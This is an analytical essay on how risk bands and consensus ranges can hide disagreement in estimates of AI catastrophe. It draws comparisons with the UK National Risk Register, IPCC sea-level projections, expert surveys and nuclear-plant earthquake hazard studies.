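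Anthropic also did not write a new risk report for Opus 4.8, because it judged the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. One judgment about Mythos Preview therefore supports the ratings of both models.

An unchanged label can also seem more reassuring than it should. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi argues that AI abilities are improving faster than alignment methods, so the risk is rising even though no disaster has happened. People who take each uneventful month as proof of safety may conclude that it is falling.

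### Britain's five bands

The British government defines its likelihood bands with numbers. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score the likelihood of each from 1 to 5, corresponding to chances below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A pandemic caused by an unknown germ, for example, scores 4.

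The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. A 5% chance works out to about 2.5% a year over two years but about 1% a year over five, so a cyberattack and a flood with the same score can have quite different annual risks.

The government department or agency responsible for a risk estimates the likelihood of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event once officials have ruled out highly unlikely ones. Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the assessment. They can correct it and point out uncertainties, but the register doesn't show their own probability estimates.

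For malicious acts, officials weigh the attackers' intentions and abilities against the weakness of their targets, and use a scale of words from the intelligence services. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, uses "remote chance" for risks from 0 to 5%, a range that covers the bottom three scores. An official given only the phrase couldn't tell a 0.1% risk from a 4% one.

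The 2025 edition does show uncertainty. Officials gave each score a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence, their assumptions and outside events that could change the risk. On the chart for an individual risk, lines from the dot show how far away the true position might be. This is more than Anthropic's cards offer, but a reader can't tell from the lines whether a department is unsure or experts disagree.

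Officials hide some uncertainty when they group sensitive risks, such as attacks on different kinds of infrastructure, and plot the average of their scores. Because the scale is logarithmic, averaging scores is similar to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose one scenario has a 0.1% chance and another a 40% chance. Their scores are 1 and 5, so the average is 3, which stands for 1–5%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 20%, which would score 4.

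AI itself is not on this chart. The 2026 edition covers how AI affects other risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it separately in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The government argued in 2025 that the usual method, scoring an event's probability and impact, works less well for problems that last for years and affect many parts of society.

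That argument is convincing for the effects of AI on jobs or on trust in the news, but less so for a sudden disaster. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied that the government keeps all risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic one (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The new risks in the 2026 guide include failures of data infrastructure and attacks on it, but not loss of control.

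If officials did score an AI catastrophe, the likelihood score would depend on whom they asked. The 2026 panel of experts gave a 0.3% chance by 2030, which would score 2. The superforecasters of 2022 gave 0.01%, which would score 1. The highest severity score in the 2025 edition starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so an event that killed 10% of Britain's population, or about seven million people, would get the same severity score as one that killed 1,001.

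### Disagreement described in words

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code. The report describes expert disagreement about the chance that people will lose control of AI and gives no consensus band. Some experts think such scenarios are implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe.

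A minister who reads this learns that experts disagree, which she couldn't learn from any of the ratings above. But she doesn't learn how many experts hold each view or how far apart they are. "Implausible" could mean one in a million or one in a hundred. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could belong to either side, since a 1% chance of an extreme disaster may well deserve attention. The 2022 tournament had already measured a similar disagreement in numbers, so a report could do the same, though the results would depend on how the questions were worded and who was recruited, as in any survey.

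### What any band loses

Even a carefully chosen band loses information. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, like the British chart, and many organisations rate each cell with a word such as "low" or "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

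Bands can give risks of very different sizes the same rating and separate risks that are almost equal. If estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, two that differ by a factor of *r*, up to ten, fall in different tenfold bands with probability log₁₀ *r*. For fivefold bands, like the middle ones in the British register, the probability is log *r* / log 5, up to a factor of five.

| One estimate is larger by a factor of | Chance of different tenfold bands | Chance of different fivefold bands |
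|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 30% | 43% |
| 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 9 | 95% | 100% |

When each band spans a factor of ten, two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of two have a 30% chance of appearing to disagree by a whole band. Two whose estimates differ by a factor of nine fall in the same band one time in twenty, and so appear to agree. Among pairs that share a band, half differ by more than a factor of about two. Narrower bands hide fewer large differences but exaggerate more small ones.

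Bands can't put two estimates of the same event in the wrong order, but they can misorder events of different severity. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, a hazard's size is their product, and a risk matrix splits both scales at 0.5. A hazard is rated "low" if both values are under 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales has a size of about 0.14 and is rated "low", while one with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has a size of only 0.065 but is rated "medium".

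Every "low" hazard on that line is larger than every "medium" one, so tossing a coin to choose the larger hazard would work better than trusting the matrix. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, which can arise when the more severe hazards are also less likely. AI catastrophe fits this description because it would be extremely severe and most people who estimate its probability think it is unlikely.

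The British scales show how large the error could be. A 0.15% chance of seven million deaths means 10,500 expected deaths, and a 10% chance of 1,500 deaths means 150. Both events would get the highest severity score, but the first would score 1 for likelihood and the second 4. The second would look much more serious, although the first has 70 times as many expected deaths.

Cox also showed that if a matrix's lowest likelihood band goes down to zero, the matrix can't consistently give its top rating to anything in that band. The band includes risks so unlikely that their expected harm is almost nothing, and a top rating would rank them above moderate risks elsewhere on the grid. So if officials accepted the superforecasters' 0.01%, no level of severity could justify the top rating, even though a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths means 80,000 expected deaths.

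The defence of bands is that the detail they remove was never reliable. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart, so the difference between 0.2% and 0.4% may be noise. This is a good reason not to base decisions on such a difference, but it doesn't justify deleting the original figures. Printing the estimates next to the band lets readers see whether a figure was close to an edge. The defence is also weaker when a band replaces a panel's estimates, because those may differ by much more than this noise could explain, as they did in the 2023 debate.

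## What a single consensus band hides

A panel can reach a single band by arithmetic or by discussion. An analyst can report the band that contains the mean or median of everyone's estimates, or the members can talk until they can all accept one figure.

Combining the experts' estimates into a single band doesn't change what any of them believes. The separate estimates still exist, so anyone who has them can recover what the report left out. But the band may describe hardly anyone on the panel: in the example panel, only two of the ten estimates fall in the consensus band.

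Discussion can change the estimates before anyone records them. Suppose half the members start at 0.1% and half at 10%, and discussion moves everyone halfway to the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. They end at 0.32% and 3.2%, so the gap shrinks from hundredfold to tenfold. That is progress if each side shared evidence the other lacked. But the band also narrows, without anyone learning more, if people move because they are tired or don't want to contradict a senior colleague.

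The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has often faced this problem. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that members write down their own assessments before the group meets. If a panel published those first assessments beside its agreed band, readers could see how much the discussion had changed members' views.

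Discussion failed to bring the two sides together on extinction by AI in 2022 and again in 2023, so a consensus band for that question would have to be calculated from their differing estimates.

### A survey of 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own over several rounds. The organisers then calculate a summary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 specialists from 37 countries. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the three rounds between September and November 2025 with colleagues from the University of Queensland.

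The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among the University of Queensland's five levels of harm, for the period up to September 2030. The top level, catastrophic harm, can mean a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or a global collapse of democracy, so it covers far more events than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

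If companies and governments take no new measures, the mean probability of catastrophic harm is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, which puts all 18 in the top band. If they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, only five risks stay above 10%, though all 24 stay at 5% or more.

Saeri and colleagues print a 95% interval beside each of the highest averages. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, but a reader can use it to estimate the spread of the experts' answers. Dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error of the mean, and multiplying that by the square root of the number of experts gives the standard deviation of their answers. The last column below assumes that everyone who claimed expertise in a risk rated it. If fewer did, the true spread was smaller.

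| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval for the mean | Experts | Estimated standard deviation of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 | 29 points |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 | 29 points |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 | 20 points |
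| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 | 20 points |

In every row, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Nobody can answer below zero, so many experts probably gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. If the answers on dangerous capabilities followed a beta distribution, the curve that Murphy and colleagues fitted to percentages, the median would be about 9%. About half of the experts would then have put this risk below 10%, even though their average is above it. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check the actual distribution.

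The three rounds don't appear to have produced agreement about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, requiring at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They didn't apply such a test to severity because they thought it unsuitable for answers that spread probability over several levels. They write that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and disagree more about risks with no past cases to learn from, such as misalignment. The mean estimate for misalignment was about 17%. Some experts thought the danger implausible with current AI designs, while others thought it could become catastrophic very quickly.

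The later rounds may not have tested experts' views much, because the organisers pre-filled each expert's previous answers to save time, so keeping an answer took no effort. Experts also disagreed about which risks worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, appeared on 26.8% of their top-three lists, about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking.

The averages also depend on where the organisers set the threshold for "catastrophic". After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% mark, which they describe as a reference level, not an objective threshold.

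News coverage of the study mostly left out these cautions. IDM, an Australian trade publication, reported that the experts judged 18 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm, and added that many risk frameworks call such a level "intolerable". MIT Sloan, the university's business school, wrote that the risks were far above standard tolerability thresholds. Saeri and colleagues had made the same comparison in their discussion. They caution against combining the 18 estimates, because they didn't ask about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

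### Agreement among language models

A narrow band can mislead even when the estimates are close together. Estimates from the 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* averaged 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the models were independent and their errors cancelled out, the standard error of their mean would be 4.6 / √241, or 0.3 percentage points, and we could be 95% confident that the true probability was between about 9.6% and 10.8%.

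But the models probably learned from many of the same sources. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and others may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. Statisticians allow for shared errors by calculating how many independent estimates a group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of estimates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent estimates. Even if it is only 0.1, they are worth fewer than ten. Nobody can measure *r* for this question, because nobody knows the true probability.

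Newer models also agree more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later, although the newer models did not give higher estimates. A consensus band based on their answers would therefore narrow over time, even if nobody learned anything about the danger. Newer models may know more about their own abilities, but shared training data could produce the same pattern, according to the study.

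The models' answers also vary with price. A typical model that costs $0.03 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) would give 7.0%, while one that costs $16 would give 13.2%. So a panel of cheap models could fall in the 1–10% band and a panel of expensive ones in the top band.

### The ice that the range left out

The IPCC's 2007 assessment shows how a consensus range can exclude the worst outcomes. Its main range for sea level rise by the end of the century was 18 to 59 cm. The computer models behind that range covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and gradual changes in the ice sheets. The range left out the full effects of faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because, according to IPCC (2007), the published literature gave no basis for estimating them.

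Scientists had already seen ice speed up in this way when the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up in early 2002 and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster. The models could not reproduce this speed-up. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus directed attention to the expected outcome and could hide more extreme ones. In the extracts published by Grist, an environmental magazine, they point out that the top of the new range was lower than in the previous assessment, even though recent observations had exposed the models' weaknesses. They thought the IPCC could have asked experts for their own estimates. They also drew a parallel with research on the ozone layer, where models from 1974 onward omitted chemical reactions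 that most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to explain the ozone hole reported in 1985.

The IPCC had disclosed the gap. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, quotes the IPCC's caveat that the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the ice flow grew in step with temperature, and that larger values could not be excluded. The IPCC's *Projected climate change and its impacts* gave no upper bound for sea-level rise. Solomon and colleagues called the criticism misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, they argued that the IPCC had stated in its assessment that no consensus was possible on fast ice loss, which some scientists suspected could add one or two metres.

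In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer and colleagues answered that "numbers are powerful" and that readers often ignore the qualifications around them. People were already quoting the 59 cm figure without its caveat. A report on AI would create the same problem if it printed "1–10%" in a table and mentioned several pages later that some experts think the risk is 50%.

The IPCC's 2010 guidance, written after an independent review of the panel's procedures, addresses some of the same weaknesses. In it, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report unlikely but severe outcomes. They also ask each team to decide early where it needs to describe a range of views and where it needs a collective one, and to agree on the process before a dispute arises. That makes it harder for a team to choose whichever form suits its conclusion.

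Under the guidance, authors should also avoid giving a number when there is little evidence and little agreement, and should describe both in words instead. Extinction by AI would therefore probably get a description like the one in the International AI Safety Report, not a consensus band.

### The case for one band

Oppenheimer and colleagues thought consensus had been useful at first. They credit the IPCC's 1990 conclusion about the speed of warming with helping bring about the United Nations climate convention, and its next assessment with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. Governments with different interests could negotiate from the same statement. But by 2007, they thought, the basic science was well established and governments had more need of a full account of the uncertainty.

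Supporters of a single band for AI could argue that governments are still at the earlier stage and need a common starting point. But climate scientists agreed on the basic conclusion, whereas AI experts still disagree about whether there is a serious risk of extinction.

A single figure for each risk also makes comparison easier for an official who has 24 risks to consider, a limited budget and no time to read every expert's reasons. The Delphi averages are useful for comparing the two policy scenarios because the same experts rated both. Average severity fell for all 24 risks when the experts assumed pragmatic measures, so they expected such measures to help even though they disagreed about the size of the danger. The averages are less useful for ranking risks. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each one, so differences between risks partly reflect who answered. The top five risks also had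 nearly equal severity scores, from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

Supporters can also say that a single band is harder to quote selectively. If a report gives a range from 0.02% to 50%, a company can quote the low end and a campaigner the high end. But people can still quote a consensus band without its caveats or the possibilities it excludes. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, Oppenheimer complained that Bjørn Lomborg, a writer who plays down the danger of climate change, was using the IPCC's sea-level range to argue that the problem was small.

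### When one band is sound

A single band is a fair summary when most of the spread comes from each expert's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between experts. The table shows three invented panels. In each, a typical member's own standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, and the members' central estimates follow a bell curve on a log scale. The last column gives the share of central estimates inside a tenfold band around the panel's middle.

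| Standard deviation of the central estimates | Share of total variance from disagreement | Members inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 orders of magnitude | 4% | Nearly all |
| 0.5 | 50% | 68% |
| 1 | 80% | 38% |

A consensus band accurately represents almost everyone on the first panel, but most members of the last panel would reject it. The AI experts of 2022 were closer to the last panel. Their estimates of extinction risk were widely spread, and only about a third would fall in the 1–10% band, which contains their median.

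Even when different groups have the same median, a single band can leave out many of their forecasters. Two surveys of epidemic risk both had a median of 0.3%, but a tenfold band around that figure would leave out at least half the forecasters in the second survey, by Parry and colleagues.

Close agreement is also weak evidence when the members rely on the same sources, as the language models probably do. If the whole panel leaves out a danger because nobody can estimate it, the members may agree closely on a range that is too low, as the climate models did. A panel can guard against this by listing what its estimates exclude in the same table as the band. It could also print the share of members whose own estimates fall inside the band, so that readers don't mistake a 1–10% band for agreement when it contains only a third of the experts' estimates.

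## What the widest band shows and hides

A report can cover every estimate on the panel by giving the lowest and highest. For the example panel, that range is 0.02% to 50%. The top is 2,500 times the bottom, and the two ends fall in the lowest and highest of the four bands. If the organiser rounds the range outwards to whole bands, it becomes 0.01–100%, which excludes only risks below 1 in 10,000.

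The widest band, 0.02–50%, includes the estimates of all ten panel members, whereas the consensus band left out eight. A minister who sees it, with a note that its ends are the lowest and highest answers, at least learns that the panel disagrees.

### One person at each edge

The range depends only on the lowest and highest of the ten estimates. It would be the same if nine members had given 0.02% and one had given 50%, or if one had given 0.02% and nine had given 50%. The median would be 0.02% in the first case and 50% in the second.

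One forecaster can also move an edge of the band a long way. If the most sceptical forecaster had written 0.0001% instead of 0.02%, the top of the band would be 500,000 times the bottom. An answer of exactly zero would make the ratio infinite.

The widest band can be too narrow because it leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. In the invented unsure panel, every member gave 1% but thought anything from 0.1% to 10% plausible, so the panel's widest band would have no width.

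### Why larger panels get wider bands

Adding a member to a panel can widen the range of its estimates but never narrow it. If an organiser picks members at random from a large population of experts, the eleventh member's estimate is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the eleven, so it has a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of being the new lowest or highest. On average, the range of a panel of *n* people covers (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the population's estimates.

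The table shows the effect for a population whose estimates follow a bell curve on a log scale, centred on 1%, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude.

| Panel size | Typical lowest and highest estimates | Ratio | Average share of the population inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26% and 3.8% | 15 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.17% and 5.9% | 35 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.056% and 18% | 320 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.024% and 42% | 1,700 | 99.8% |

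The ten-person study and the thousand-person study draw from the same population, but a reader comparing them would probably conclude that the larger one had found a far more divided field.

The 100-billionfold range among the tournament's superforecasters is far wider than the 20,000-fold range among the sceptics of 2023. But the first came from 88 people and the second from 11, whom the organisers had chosen for their low estimates. The two ranges alone don't show how much of the difference comes from group size, how much from selection and how much from real differences of opinion.

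### Cutting off the ends

A trimmed band leaves out a fixed share of the estimates at each end. The most common version runs from the 10th percentile (the value a tenth of the estimates fall below) to the 90th. In the population above, those limits are 0.23% and 4.4%. A larger panel gives more precise estimates of the limits without pushing them further apart, so trimmed bands from studies of different sizes are roughly comparable.

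With a panel of ten, the result depends on how the organiser defines a percentile. One common rule puts the 10th percentile halfway between the lowest two estimates, and a simpler one drops the lowest and highest estimates.

| Band for the example panel | Range | Ratio | Members inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 0.02–50% | 2,500 | 10 |
| 10th to 90th percentile, halfway rule | 0.035–35% | 1,000 | 8 |
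| Without the lowest and highest | 0.05–20% | 400 | 8 |
| Middle half | 0.2–15% | 75 | 6 |

Both versions that keep eight members still reach into all four bands, so trimming doesn't make this panel look united. A trimmed band, like the median, also ignores how good the reasons for an extreme estimate are.

### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

American officials faced a similar choice over the earthquake risk at nuclear power plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Strong earthquakes are rare there, but one struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and government geologists had warned that another could happen there or elsewhere near the east coast. In the 1980s, two teams studied the danger, one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the other for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body.

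Both teams asked experts how often earthquakes might occur, and Livermore also asked experts how strongly the ground would shake. Each team used these judgments to calculate hazard curves, which give the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Different assumptions produced different curves, so each site had many, which the teams summarized with a mean, a median and percentiles.

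The two studies ranked the sites in much the same order but disagreed about the size of the risk. Hanks (1997), in *Imperfect science*, reports that the medians generally agreed, while the means differed at several sites by a factor of a hundred or more. But a National Research Council panel that included Hanks compared the curves at three sites and found that Livermore's median was also well above EPRI's at two of them. Livermore's range from the 15th to the 85th percentile was much wider too.

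Livermore's means were high because a few extreme curves dominated them. The US Department of Energy (DOE) examined the problem in its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992). Livermore had 2,750 curves for DOE's Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. According to DOE, the highest curve supplied 13% of the mean, and the highest 21, fewer than 1% of the total, supplied about half. If all the curves counted equally, the highest was about 360 times the mean. It implied a 1 in 7.6 chance each year of shaking stronger than a quarter of the force of gravity, which looked far too high given the region's earthquake history.

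The widest band for Savannah River would have had the highest curve as its upper edge. Consultants suspected that some of the highest curves came from how an expert's earthquake rates were converted from one scale to another. If so, the edge of the band would have come from a calculation that no expert meant to endorse.

At other sites, Livermore's analysts found that their results were extremely sensitive to the judgment of one ground-motion specialist, known as Expert 5, especially where a plant stood on rock. DOE reports that for this kind of reason they considered the mean a relatively poor way to compare sites. Expert 5 had relied partly on Californian data. Critics said that his model fitted eastern earthquakes badly, and one consulting firm recommended deleting it from the calculations. Expert 5 later changed the model.

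A DOE working group decided against using the mean from either the Livermore or the EPRI study as the single hazard curve. Livermore's mean was generally above the 85th percentile of its own curves, and the group thought that DOE should not let curves above that percentile dominate its choices. It regarded the medians as the most stable estimates. It also distrusted EPRI's extremes, because EPRI had used only three ground-motion models and DOE thought it might have understated the uncertainty.

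The Nuclear Regulatory Commission went beyond trimming. Sobel (1994) describes how Livermore questioned its experts again to better estimate their uncertainty, then revised the figures for 69 sites. Livermore's researchers concluded that the original gap came from the way the teams had obtained the experts' judgments. Once they allowed for this, the means differed only by small factors, according to the National Research Council. Much of the apparent hundredfold disagreement about earthquakes therefore came from how the experts were questioned.

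### Centre, body and range

In 1993, the Commission, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, known as SSHAC, to recommend a better procedure. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, describe four levels of study, from a single analyst reading the literature to a full panel. For the most disputed questions, the full panel works as follows:

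1. A small team of facilitators chooses a varied panel and agrees with it in advance on the grounds for removing a member.
2. Supporters of each model explain and defend it at workshops, using the same data.
3. Each panel member weighs all the models as a neutral evaluator, then gives a best estimate and a range of uncertainty.
4. Each member also estimates what the whole community of informed scientists would conclude from the same evidence.
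5. The facilitators combine the answers into one distribution, ask the panel to check it, and take responsibility for the result.

The members need to agree only on how informed opinion is divided, which is easier than agreeing on the answer. In a trial workshop, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model to use, but their weights were very similar when they could spread their support over several models.

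The committee also wanted a better way to treat outliers, which it defined as experts whose views are far from everyone else's and who cannot support them with solid data or reasoning. Equal weighting gives an outlier on a panel of five a fifth of the total weight. If only one specialist in a hundred would hold the outlier's view, Budnitz and colleagues suggest a weight of 1/100. On the example panel, giving the 50% estimate that weight and sharing the rest equally would lower the mean from 9.3% to 5.3%.

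This would be hard to justify for AI. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25% or more, so an expert who says 50% is not a one-in-a-hundred outlier. The committee could also check an earthquake model against recorded earthquakes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. And it worried less about very low estimates because they barely change a mean, whereas the lowest estimate affects the widest band as much as the highest does.

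The procedure's stated aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of informed opinion. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, explain that the centre is roughly the median, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers the credible alternatives. Later studies use the phrase "technically defensible" interpretations, which shifts the emphasis from who holds a view to how well the evidence supports it.

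Even without workshops, a report could describe the example panel in one line, giving a median of 1.75%, six of ten estimates between 0.2% and 15%, and a full range of 0.02% to 50%. That description would distinguish it from a panel with nine members at 0.02% and one at 50%.

Hanks and colleagues point out that the guidelines include no measure of whether a study has captured the centre, body and range. In AI, people would also dispute who belongs to the informed community, since safety researchers and other AI academics have very different average views. Experts may misjudge their colleagues' opinions too, as the strongest believers in AI risk did in the 2022 tournament.

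### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Someone who sees a band from 0.02% to 50% may decide that such numbers are useless to a government. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability has no authority unless the forecaster can justify it to a sceptic. They reissued the essay in 2026 and wrote in its preface that the newer estimates are no more rigorous.

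They distinguish three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can use past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in the past resembles human extinction by AI closely enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, for example, are not evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers can partly do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is subjective judgment, which the surveys depend on. They complain that the resulting figures "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

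Their other argument is about legitimacy. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, some companies and researchers will be worse off, and officials owe them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

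The earthquake studies show that probabilities can be useful even when estimates vary widely. Regulators faced a hundredfold gap between estimates, found out why they differed, and kept using probabilities. But they had earthquake records and a physical theory of how shaking travels, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI forecasts lack both kinds of support. The example is therefore a better reply to people who object only to the width of the band than to Narayanan and Kapoor.

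Harford has a different worry, which would remain even if the numbers were accurate. He describes a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think about what form it would take. Even a perfect forecast of the total would not have helped them foresee laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a minister who knew that the risk of an AI catastrophe was exactly 2% would not know whether to guard against engineered diseases or loss of control.

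The main reply to both objections comes from Tetlock's work on forecasting. He found that experts who avoid numbers tend to make predictions too vague for anyone to hold them to account. Harford gives the example of a warning that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", without defining a crisis or giving a deadline. Verbal estimates can also hide more disagreement than any band. All five forecasters on the example panel might call an AI catastrophe "unlikely", even though their highest estimate is 150 times their lowest.

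This reply is convincing about vague language, but it doesn't answer the demand for justification, because a guess can be precise without being justified. A report could partly meet that demand by printing each expert's reasons beside the estimate, as SSHAC's procedure requires. Carlsmith's six steps do something similar, since a critic can dispute each one.

The demand for justification applies to low estimates too. If nobody can justify 50% well enough to support restrictions, an estimate of 0.02% can't show that they are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. But someone who thinks it falls on the companies creating the danger could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the numbers and still favour restrictions.

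## What separate bands for each group show and hide

The widest band for the example panel, 0.02–50%, shows that the members disagree but not whether their disagreement follows a pattern. Treating each kind of estimator as a separate panel with its own band can show a pattern. The organiser must still choose a rule for turning each group's estimates into a band.

| Rule for making the band | Forecasters | Domain experts |
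|---|---|---|
| Tenfold band that contains the median | 0.1–1% | 10–100% |
| Middle three of the five estimates | 0.05–0.5% | 4–20% |
| Lowest to highest | 0.02–3% | 0.5–50% |

A minister can learn from any of these rows that the experts on this panel are more worried than the forecasters, which she couldn't learn from the consensus band or the widest band. Group bands also depend less on how many people of each kind the organiser invites. Doubling the number of experts without adding new opinions more than doubled the whole panel's median, but would leave both groups' medians unchanged.

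The first row makes the panel look more divided than it is. A forecaster's estimate of 3% and an expert's of 4% both fall in the tenfold gap between its two bands, but a reader could conclude from the gap that nobody gave an estimate between 1% and 10%. These two people nearly agree, yet the report would put their groups on opposite sides of the gap. Only five of the ten members gave estimates inside their own group's band. In the last row, the bands overlap from 0.5% to 3%.

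### Whether the label marks the dividing line

On the example panel, the range within each group is wider than the gap between the group medians. The highest forecaster estimate is 150 times the lowest and the highest expert estimate is 100 times the lowest, while the medians differ by a factor of 75. Separate bands hide this because they suggest that the main disagreement is between the groups.

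Ranges depend on the extremes, so it also helps to compare people in pairs. Of the 25 possible pairs of one expert and one forecaster, the expert gives the higher estimate in 23, the forecaster does in one, and one is tied. The experts' share minus the forecasters' share, a measure called Cliff's delta, is 0.88. It is 0 when neither group tends to be higher and 1 when every expert is above every forecaster. On this panel, a person's label is a good guide to whether they are more worried than someone in the other group, but a poor guide to how worried they are.

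Real groups can be much harder to tell apart. In the 2025 paper on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues compared experts with superforecasters on questions about AI progress, and the average difference on this measure was about 0.1. If there were no ties, the expert would expect faster progress in about 55 of every 100 pairs of one expert and one superforecaster, and the superforecaster would in the other 45. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts, while superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. The more cautious group can change with the topic. The median superforecaster expected 45% of new drug sales in 2040 to come from drugs AI discovered, and the median expert expected 25%.

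Professions differed even less, with only 32 of 408 comparisons between them showing a significant difference. Murphy and colleagues point out that this casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical of AI progress and company employees are optimistic about it.

They also caution that comparisons between groups of only 68 to 119 people are less likely to detect differences. If the answers follow a bell curve, a comparison between two groups of 70 would miss, about four times in five, a gap as large as the average one between experts and superforecasters. The professions could therefore differ slightly on many questions without the tests detecting it.

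A more serious limitation is that these questions were about AI's progress and use. People who agree about how fast AI will improve may still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Safety researchers and other respondents were split in Field's survey, which suggests that professional labels may matter more for questions about danger, though the comparison included only about ten safety researchers.

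The groups overlap even in their estimates of danger. In the 2022 tournament, forecasts of extinction by AI had more than three times as much variance among the AI experts as between them and the superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's forecasts about biological disasters and places the median superforecaster at roughly the 15th to 20th percentile of the domain experts. So about one expert in six was no more worried about these disasters than the typical superforecaster.

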